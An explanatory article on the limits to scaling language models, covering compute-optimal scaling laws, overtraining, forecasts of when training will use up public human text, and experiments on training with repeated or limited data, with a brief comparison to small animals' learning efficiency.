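# Limits to scaling AI models: training data, computing power and the comparison with small animals

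## What it takes to train a larger model

A large language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means making them bigger, training them on more text and using more computation. Researchers disagree about how far scaling can go, because the supply of human writing or computing power may not keep pace. They also disagree about how far it has already gone. One way to judge its progress so far is to compare AI systems with small animals such as bees, chicks and mice, which can do a lot with very few resources.

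### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A model contains a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The program combines them with the input, mostly by multiplying and adding, and whatever the model has learned is stored in their values. Theseus, the maze-learning mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950, had 40 parameters by Our World in Data's count, while OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion.

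Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, though this varies slightly with the software that splits the text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts the figure at around 0.8. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model receives a passage from a web page or a book and produces probabilities for the next token. The training program compares these with the token that follows, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this process with more text, usually processing a million tokens or more for each adjustment. One full pass through the collected text is an epoch, so a run of several epochs processes more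 tokens than the dataset contains. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful outcomes), start from the pretrained model.

The standard measure of a model's prediction error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Researchers usually compute it on text that they held back from training. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

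Computation comes in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number that a machine performs per second. The total for one model is its training compute, C, and a short formula approximates it from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

C = 6ND

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working backward through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in more detail for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the formula's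 result.

### The scaling law

Loss falls so regularly as models and datasets grow that researchers can fit a curve to many small, cheap runs and use it to forecast an expensive one. Such a curve is a scaling law. The best-known version, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their runs: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

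E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the preceding words rarely determine the next one completely, so even an ideal predictor would often be wrong. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18%. The term A/N^a is the loss added because the model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^b is the loss added because it was trained on too little text to learn them.

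Because the formula adds these terms, more parameters cannot remove the loss caused by too little training text, and more text cannot remove the loss caused by too few parameters. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the constants above, its predicted loss of 1.99 is the sum of the irreducible 1.69, about 0.05 from limited size and about 0.25 from limited text. Adding parameters can reduce only the 0.05, so an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would still have a loss of 1.94. Similarly, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on infinite text would still have a loss of about 1.77.

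The exact values depend on the fit, and a shortage of either model size or training text may limit a model more than simply adding the two terms implies. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) found that a formula adding the terms had about three times the error of one in which the larger term dominates. In the second formula, whichever of size and text is scarcer largely determines the loss. The fit used only small models, with at most 271 million parameters.

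Lowering the loss also takes much more compute. Halving the size term, which has an exponent of 0.34, takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the text term, which has an exponent of 0.28, takes nearly 12 times as many tokens. Doing both takes about 90 times as much compute.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Until 2022 most chose the larger model. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that, with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers trained most of the big models of the period on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of the model's size.

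Hoffmann and colleagues checked this by training over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In the most direct of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes on each, and plotted final loss against size. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, the compute-optimal point. Smaller models had too few parameters, and larger ones used up the budget before they had seen enough text. As the budget grew, the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens increased at nearly the same rate. The result works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. By Hoffmann and colleagues' account, Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they planned every run for the same number of tokens, which made shorter training look worse than it needed to be.

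The team then tested the prediction at full scale by training a model named Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion). On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

The ratio has held up reasonably well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the formula using three ways of counting the models' parameters, and the optimum stayed around 20 tokens per parameter each time. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other groups also found that model size and the amount of training text should grow roughly in proportion, though the best ratio can be lower when the text is of higher quality. But the 2022 paper's own estimates vary widely for a model of 1 trillion parameters. Its first method gives 21 trillion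 tokens, its second 27 trillion, and its third, which uses the fitted constants quoted above, 94 trillion. The ratio of 20 is therefore a decent rule of thumb, but it is less reliable for models far larger than those used to derive it.

For a sense of what the rule implies today, take a budget of 5×10^26 FLOP. That is the approximate training compute of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists as the largest known training run. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would need some 16,000 years for it at a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. (Forecasters often express computing capacity as a number of such chips, or H100-equivalents.) With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, and the compute formula becomes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Then

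N = √(5×10^26 / 120) ≈ 2 trillion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 41 trillion tokens

which is the text of about 300 million novels. The example borrows only Grok 4's budget; xAI may have divided it quite differently.

At a fixed ratio of training tokens (D) to parameters (N), compute grows with the square of N, so a fourfold compute budget doubles both N and D. At 2×10^27 FLOP, the compute-optimal model has 4 trillion parameters and needs 82 trillion tokens. A budget 100 times larger needs ten times as much text.

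### Overtraining

Developers now routinely train models on far more data than the Chinchilla optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. That optimum minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. A developer who expects heavy use will therefore accept a less efficient training run to get a smaller model. The case for overtraining is stronger when a system samples many answers to the same question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that overtraining is then the efficient choice if the compute budget covers both training and sampling.

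A model is called "overtrained" when it is trained on so much text that the same compute would have lowered the loss more in a larger model. The extra text still lowers the loss, and the term does not imply that it damages the model.

Huang and colleagues checked 257 models whose developers had published both numbers. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. These figures are for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a fraction of the network. For them the N in C = 6ND is the number of active parameters, those that work on a given token, and the choice of count changes the picture a great deal, as figures from Epoch AI show:

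| Model | Developer | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | DeepMind | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B (2024) | Meta | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | Meta | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot AI | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |

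DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 have almost the same ratio of training data to total parameters as Chinchilla, but their ratio of training data to active parameters is about twenty times higher than Chinchilla's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models whose developers publish the parameters.

Overtraining makes any shortage of text occur sooner. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same 5×10^26 FLOP trains a dense model of about 650 billion parameters on 129 trillion tokens, roughly three times the compute-optimal amount.

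### Larger, better, and better at what

Whether models can get larger depends on the supply of training data and computing power. Villalobos and colleagues expect training sets to match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. Meanwhile, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

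A larger model is not necessarily better. The scaling law gives reason to expect lower loss only if the amount of training text grows with the model. Lovelace and colleagues point out that the law also treats every training token as new, an assumption that fails once a developer starts repeating text. The law is also extrapolated well beyond the data behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and they noticed that the trend curved at large amounts of computing power, which may mean that the best model size is even smaller than the law predicts.

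L measures only how well a model predicts text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and beat it in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse in college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. The text the two models wrote without a prompt was nearly the same in average toxicity (0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, as scored by an automatic classifier). Even an accurate forecast of L does not show whether the next model will be able to plan a route or keep track of an object that has gone out of sight.

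Bees, chicks and mice learn capably with small brains and little data. A worker honeybee has around a million neurons and a few weeks of flying in which to learn where the flowers are and how to get home, and it does so without trillions of examples. Animals therefore set a standard for sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. They also help in judging the effects of scale. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP fails at something a chick does in its first days, scaling has not yet produced that ability, and the next question is whether more scaling would produce it or whether the training lacks something else. If the model matches the chick, the comparison gives some idea of what scaling achieved. Estimates of the computation that an animal's brain performs can also inform a guess at how much more computing power might be needed.

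## How much human text exists and when models will have used it

A compute-optimal training run with Grok 4's computing budget would take about 41 trillion tokens. For comparison, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much human-written text developers can collect, first in 2022 and again in 2024 with a different method. The 2024 estimate is much larger, at about 300 trillion tokens, and is the basis for their forecast that models will have used all of this text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

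### Sizing the web

The 2024 estimate starts from the indexed web, the pages that a search engine can return. Villalobos and colleagues inferred the size of Google's index from word counts. If a word appears on one in every thousand pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words, from common to rare, using word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, has about 75 billion distinct addresses.

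The estimate could be too high because Villalobos and colleagues used result counts from Google's interface for programmers, which are about twice those on its ordinary search page. It could also be too low because their sample may contain too much English. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one survey puts the share on the whole web at 20%. If the survey is right, the index could be up to 2.25 times larger than they thought. Both possible errors are small compared with the estimate's interval, which spans a factor of twelve.

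Multiplying the median page count by roughly 1,750 tokens of plain text per page gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that draws each quantity from its full range of plausible values gives 510 trillion, which Villalobos and colleagues use as their figure for the raw stock.

Much of that is spam, menus and near-copies of other pages, so they scaled the figure down for quality. They then scaled it up because a developer can train on good text several times with little loss, which they say multiplies the usable amount by two to five. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Since the two adjustments together multiply the raw figure by about 0.6, the share of web text that counts as good enough must be between 12% and 30%. The 300 trillion therefore represents perhaps 60 to 150 trillion different tokens, each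 read two to five times, so multiplying it again for repeated training would count the repetition twice.

### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues assume that the average internet user writes a constant amount, so the amount of new text grows only with the number of users. That number is levelling off as most of the world comes online. When models will have used all the available text therefore depends mostly on how fast training sets grow, which they projected in two ways.

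One projection simply extends the historical growth of training sets. The other starts from a forecast of the compute in the largest training run and works out how much text a compute-optimal model would need. With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6ND becomes

D = √(20C / 6)

This gives 13 trillion tokens each for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which were both trained with an estimated 5×10^25 FLOP. Their developers never published the real numbers, but the estimate is close to the 15 trillion tokens that Meta disclosed for Llama 3.

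The two projections are nearly the same until about 2030. After that, the compute-based one slows because spending, electricity and chip production cannot keep growing at recent rates. Villalobos and colleagues gave the two equal weight and estimated when demand for training text will equal the supply. Their median estimate is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. They expect the effective stock to be closer to 400 trillion tokens by then, which corresponds to a training run of about 5×10^28 FLOP.

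Villalobos and colleagues estimated how far overtraining would bring the date forward by modelling a developer who maximises profit when demand depends on the model's quality and price. The most profitable policy ranged from nearly compute-optimal training to a hundred times as many tokens per parameter, depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price. Fivefold overtraining would use up the stock by 2027, and hundredfold overtraining by 2025. Since 2025 has passed and no developer has disclosed a training set anywhere near 300 trillion tokens, the hundredfold case can be disregarded for the largest models with published training-set sizes.

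### Counting from Grok 4

The forecast is easier to check by hand starting from the estimated training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens has 15 trillion parameters, and training it takes 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion = 2.7×10^28 FLOP, or 54 times the Grok 4 estimate. If the largest run grows fivefold every year, it reaches that level in log 54 / log 5 ≈ 2.5 years, around the end of 2027. At 100 tokens per parameter, the model has 3 trillion parameters and training takes 5.4×10^27 FLOP, or 11 times the Grok 4 estimate. At the same growth rate, the largest run reaches that level in a year and a half, at the end of 2026.

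These dates change little even if the estimate of the stock is wrong by a factor of three. The need for text grows with the square root of compute, so a year's fivefold growth in compute raises it only about 2.2-fold. If the true stock is 100 trillion tokens, the lower end of the interval, models reach the limit about 16 months earlier, and if it is 1,000 trillion, they reach it 18 months later.

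The timing also depends on how fast computing power grows. In *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2025) estimates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems is growing 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. At that pace, models in the first calculation would reach the limit in a little over three years instead of two and a half. Reinforcement learning would delay the limit further, because compute used for it doesn't go into training on human text.

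### What changed between 2022 and 2024

In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with a median estimate in 2024. They defined high-quality text as writing that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for scientific papers or upvotes for links on Reddit. To estimate how much existed, they looked at three well-known training sets, in which about half of the text came from the web, 15 to 20% from books and 10 to 20% from scientific papers, with smaller amounts of code and news. They then estimated the total number of digitised books, papers and public code files, assumed that these would make up 30 to 50% of a larger set with a similar mix, and arrived at about 9 trillion words. They counted all other text as low-quality and expected it to last until at least 2030.

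Two experimental results overturned this division. One group of researchers showed in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections. Web pages are far more plentiful than books, so this raised the estimate about fivefold. Another group found that models can train on the same text several times without much harm, which added the further factor of two to five. Applied to roughly 10 trillion tokens, the two corrections give 100 to 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure.

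The estimated stock grew about thirtyfold, and the median date for using it up moved by four years, from 2024 to 2028. The old forecast had predicted demand fairly well. By 2024, Llama 3's training set was larger than the old estimate of all high-quality text. This had no dramatic effect because developers had learned to find good text among the pages that the old forecast had excluded. The 2024 estimate of the stock also depends on judging which pages are worth training on. Better filters could raise it again, but it could also be too high if the largest models need cleaner text than small experiments suggest.

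### Growth of the web, machine-written pages and blocked crawlers

Google's index hasn't grown steadily for about a decade, although the number of internet users rises by 1.8% a year and Wikipedia's page count by 2.6%. Villalobos and colleagues offer several explanations. Between 2% and 16% of web links stop working each year, which may cancel much of the growth. Google may also be keeping its index within a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages, or the measurements may miss growth outside the West. Which explanation is right hardly matters for the forecast, because even if the stock grew by 7% a year for five years, the extra text would delay the limit by about five months.

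Machine-written text is harder to account for. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to the total number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. Only part of this ends up on public pages, but counting search results does not distinguish it from human writing. Villalobos and colleagues checked whether changes in word use distort their method and found a difference of less than 10%, but the pages they checked were from 2013 to 2021, before ChatGPT. A new measurement of the index could therefore show growth even if the amount of human text had not increased. Developers who want human writing have to filter new pages or rely more on older crawls.

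Publishers can also withdraw text from the supply. A website's robots.txt file lists the pages that automated collection programs, called crawlers, may copy. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, examined 14,000 web domains used in common training sets. Within about a year, publishers closed roughly 5% of the tokens in C4, a common web dataset, to AI crawlers. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%. Websites' terms of service restricted 45% of the dataset.

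A robots.txt file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore. Blocking by network companies is harder to evade. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, announced in July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default for new customers.

If developers lost 45% of the stock, which is a pessimistic assumption, they would run out of text about nine months sooner, with demand growing 2.2-fold a year. The real loss is probably smaller for old text, since copies from earlier crawls still exist, and larger for new reporting and other writing that publishers guard most closely. Developers can still pay for some of that writing. DeepSeek, for example, lists both licensed third-party data and public web pages among its pretraining sources.

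### Private text, images and video

The public web holds only part of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues made rough estimates for other sources, accurate at best to a factor of ten:

| Source | Tokens, or the equivalent in text | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed web, before adjustments | 510 trillion | Pages in Google's index and their average length |
| Social media and other closed platforms | 760 trillion | Posts on four platforms, scaled up by each one's share of web traffic |
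| Instant messages | over 1,000 trillion | 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps |
| Email, one year | 625 trillion | 300 billion emails a day, of which 10% are unique |
| Images | a few hundred trillion | Ten years of photographs at 30 tokens each |
| Video | about 1,000 trillion | Ten years of YouTube uploads, scaled up by YouTube's share of traffic |

The figure for closed platforms shows how rough these estimates are. It is 760 trillion tokens, the geometric mean of four results that include 3,000 trillion from scaling up Facebook and 140 trillion from scaling up Reddit. The estimate for messages also seems to convert words to tokens the wrong way round. Villalobos and colleagues count an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens when it should be about 7, though this apparent error makes no difference at this level of precision.

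Adding closed platforms and messages to a high estimate of the web gives some 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the limit by about a year and a half. Probably no developer could use them all. People wrote their messages without expecting a company to train a model on them, and such training would seriously breach their privacy and invite lawsuits. The text also belongs to competing companies. Facebook's posts and comments come to about 100 trillion tokens before any filtering, which would give Meta a real advantage over its rivals.

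The amount that images and video add to the supply of training data depends on how many tokens of text they are worth. One study estimated that an image contains as much information as three or more tokens of text, while image-reading models often use hundreds of tokens to represent one. Villalobos and colleagues took a middle value of 30. On that basis, the world's images and its video are each roughly comparable in size to the text on the web, so even if a second of video taught a model as much as 30 tokens of text, all the video online would delay running out of training data by only about a year. But video is much easier to produce than text. If the 7 billion camera sensors made in 2020 all recorded for a year, they could capture a thousand times as much video as the web now holds, though it is unclear whether a language model would learn much about law or chemistry from it.

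AI developers could pay people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues consider this uneconomical for general pretraining and put more hope in synthetic data, which works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics.

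### Why sparse models may need more text

The forecasts above use ratios for dense models, but many recent models are mixtures of experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a network with small sub-networks called experts. Shared experts process every token, while a scoring function selects a few of the many routed experts for each token. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about one in 33, for each token.

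This design changes the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. A dense model has to do more arithmetic on every token to store more patterns, while the idle experts in a sparse model add storage with almost no extra arithmetic. It is therefore better to keep the active part small and use the saved compute to train on more text. In one set of experiments at 10^21 FLOP, the best number of active parameters fell from 2.9 billion for a dense model to 1.3 billion for a model that used a twentieth of its parameters at a time. With the same compute, the sparse model could train on more than twice as many tokens, which made its ratio of tokens to active parameters about five times as high.

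Nesov bases his case for an early data shortage on these experiments. He infers that a model using one in 8 of its parameters needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model using one in 32 needs about six times as many. Meta had found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for its dense Llama 3.1-405B, so Nesov uses 240 for the sparser design. A training run of 4×10^27 FLOP, which he thought possible in 2026, would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 240 trillion in all of Common Crawl before filtering. A run of 5×10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion.

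At the same ratio, a developer would use up the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens with a training run of about 2.3×10^27 FLOP, 4.5 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach that level by the middle of 2026, less than a year after Grok 4.

That date depends on a long extrapolation. The largest experiments behind the ratio used millions of times less compute than the runs Nesov discusses, and the ratio of 40 comes from one company's dataset. The comparison also assumes that text is plentiful. Li, Lo and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?* that researchers had hardly studied how sparse and dense models compare when total parameters, compute and data are all equal, which is closer to the situation of a developer short of text. Such a developer can also depart from the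 ratio that would be best with unlimited data, using more active parameters and fewer tokens and giving up some of the efficiency of the sparse design. Nesov's argument therefore better supports expecting smaller gains from sparsity than setting a date when training must stop.

### How much of the stock developers are using

Several makers of open models still publish their token counts. According to Nesov, in 2025 Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. DeepSeek gives more than 32 trillion for both versions of its 2026 model, V4. The largest of these counts is 13% of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. That percentage understates how much of the available text was used, because the effective stock includes repeated reading of the same text. If the 40 trillion tokens are all different, they amount to between a quarter and two thirds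 of the distinct text that Villalobos and colleagues consider good enough.

The published counts more than doubled between Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 Scout in 2025, but DeepSeek's 2026 figure was slightly lower. Three companies are too few to establish a plateau, and the developers of the largest closed models don't disclose what they use.

A developer can train a model on a lot of text with a modest amount of computing power. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 32 trillion tokens, or some 650 per active parameter. By the usual formula, this took about 9×10^24 FLOP, around 2% of the estimate for Grok 4. A developer who enlarged the model and its training set in the same proportion would reach 300 trillion tokens at about 8×10^26 FLOP, less than twice the estimate for Grok 4. The largest training runs therefore cannot keep using the ratios of tokens to active parameters now common among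 open models for much longer unless new text becomes available.

Even then, a developer could keep enlarging the model while the amount of text stayed fixed. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the benefit using a refitted Chinchilla formula, with the text held at 300 trillion tokens. Adding parameters could improve the model by as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute-optimal scaling, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They expect progress to continue this way, at a slowing rate, for another three to six years before the loss stops falling.

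## Training experiments with a fixed supply of text

A developer who has run out of new text can still train longer on the old text, train a larger model on it, or train several models. Researchers can test these options before any real shortage by training only on a small sample of web text, with far more compute than is normal for that amount. They then measure the loss on held-out text. If a new method needs only 200 million tokens to reach the loss that the usual method reaches with 400 million, it has doubled data efficiency.

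### Repeating the same text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models on samples of C4. In one of their largest comparisons, two models with 8.7 billion parameters processed the same total number of tokens. One trained on 178 billion distinct tokens once, and the other trained on 44 billion four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

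With more repetition the benefit shrinks. Muennighoff and colleagues described this with a formula for the effective amount of text, D′, meaning the amount of new text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at about 15. Four epochs are then equivalent to one epoch on 3.7U distinct tokens, 16 epochs are equivalent to 10.5U, and no amount of repetition is equivalent to more than 16U. In practice, they found useful gains up to about 16 epochs and very little after that. Villalobos and colleagues used this work in their estimate of the data stock. They took from it that repetition could multiply the effective stock by at most 3 to 15 times, then lowered the upper end to 5 because nobody trains for as many epochs as 15 would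 require.

Getting the most out of a small sample takes a lot of compute. For 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model has about 7 million parameters and is trained on the text once. The lowest loss was less than half of that model's, but reaching it took 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, or about 7,000 times the compute.

One weakness of the formula is that it allows the benefit of repetition to level off but never to reverse. In some runs, including those with 44 epochs, the loss on unseen text started to rise partway through training. This is overfitting. The model improves on its training text by memorising details of particular passages, and these details make its predictions on other text worse.

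### Unlimited compute and 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if text were scarce but computing power were not. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 1,500 novels. They began with the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model, choosing the best number of epochs for each size. Overfitting soon ended the gains. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss with this recipe was 3.75.

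Kim and colleagues then tried regularization, which makes memorising harder during training. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A parameter keeps a large value only if the training text keeps pushing it there, so a pattern that appears in many passages survives better than one that appears in a single passage. Most developers set the strength of weight decay to 0.1, following GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for their two largest models. With this change, larger models were better again, and the loss followed a smooth curve that would level off at 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

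Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, known as an ensemble, worked better still. Each model trained on the same text, but in a different order and from different random starting values. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the 3.43 that the team had predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that text often contains several clues to the same answer, and that a single model tends to rely on one of them while separately trained models pick up different ones. This may also explain why the best ensembles used somewhat overfitted models, trained with twice as many epochs and half the weight decay that suited a single model.

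To express these gains as amounts of text, the team also trained the standard recipe on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve through the results:

| Recipe, with 200 million distinct tokens | Best loss | Text the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger models | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, model size without limit | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
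| Strong weight decay, size and number of models without limit | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last figure is an estimate, made by extending one curve to infinitely many models and another to infinitely large ones. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved most of the estimated gain and was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe.

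An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computing power to run as one of its members. Distillation avoids this by training a single "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original sample. The best single model of this size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the student 3.36, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the single model. Even a student that learned from one 300-million-parameter model did better than its teacher, with a loss of about 3.43.

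### When to stop repeating

Lovelace and colleagues put overfitting into the scaling law itself. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, for at most 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs with a single epoch, used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new, and examined how far the predictions fell short of the real loss. The shortfall grew with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its text. Their simplest formula adds one term for it:

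L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The third term still falls with every epoch, so the model keeps learning from repeated text. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, and the constant P measures how severe it is. This version explains 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula.

In a fuller version of the formula, each additional epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens, the fitted constants imply that going from one epoch to eight lowers the text term from 1.41 to 0.58 and adds a penalty of about 0.14, so the model improves overall. Going on to sixteen epochs lowers the text term only to 0.43 but raises the penalty to about 0.48, so the model is worse than it was after eight.

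A developer with more compute should therefore at some point stop adding epochs and enlarge the model, even cutting the number of epochs to do so. Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice by training the model that each formula picks as best for a given budget. These are the results for 500 million distinct tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP:

| Formula used to choose the model | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
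|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeated text counted as new | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues had given nearly the opposite advice, to increase epochs faster than parameters as compute grows. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the constants in the basic scaling law used in the 2023 study. That law came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 study's own single-epoch models. When its constants are refitted to those models, the law explains 99% of the variation, and the 2023 formula then also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

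Strong weight decay reduces the harm from repeating training text. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant P by about 70%, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues needed so much of it. But it also made models worse when they trained on the text only once, at every compute budget that Lovelace and colleagues tried. For 250 million distinct tokens, their law predicts that the two settings break even at about 3.2×10^18 FLOP. At 10^19 FLOP, the best choice with strong weight decay reached a loss of 3.01, compared with 3.14 for the best choice with the usual setting.

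Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, changed the scaling law in a different way. They trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens and searched for the best number of epochs, weight decay and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for every combination. In the Chinchilla formula, doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In their runs the larger models gained more. They therefore combined size and text in a single term:

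L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

The constant r controls how strongly the scarcer of the two resources determines the result. When Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to the runs with 100 to 300 million tokens and used it to predict those with 400 million, the typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula.

Both 2026 papers find that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, but their formulas are for different decisions. Lovelace and colleagues include the number of epochs, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can use their law to divide that compute between repeating the text and enlarging the model. Xu and colleagues leave out the number of epochs because they assume the developer can find the best one. Their formula estimates the lowest loss that a given model size and amount of text allow, however much compute that takes.

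### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks, whereas a standard model learns to predict the next token. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To write, the model starts with a passage containing only blanks and fills them in over several rounds. Training hides different tokens in each epoch, so the same passage gives the model a new exercise every time.

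In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 standard autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. After one epoch the diffusion models were much worse. But on 100 million tokens they kept improving for 500 epochs and reached a loss of 3.55, while the best standard model stopped improving at 50 epochs, with a loss of 3.71. Repeated text was almost as good as new text for about 100 epochs with diffusion models, rather than the four found for standard models. The fitted value of R* was about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 31 for the standard models in the same study.

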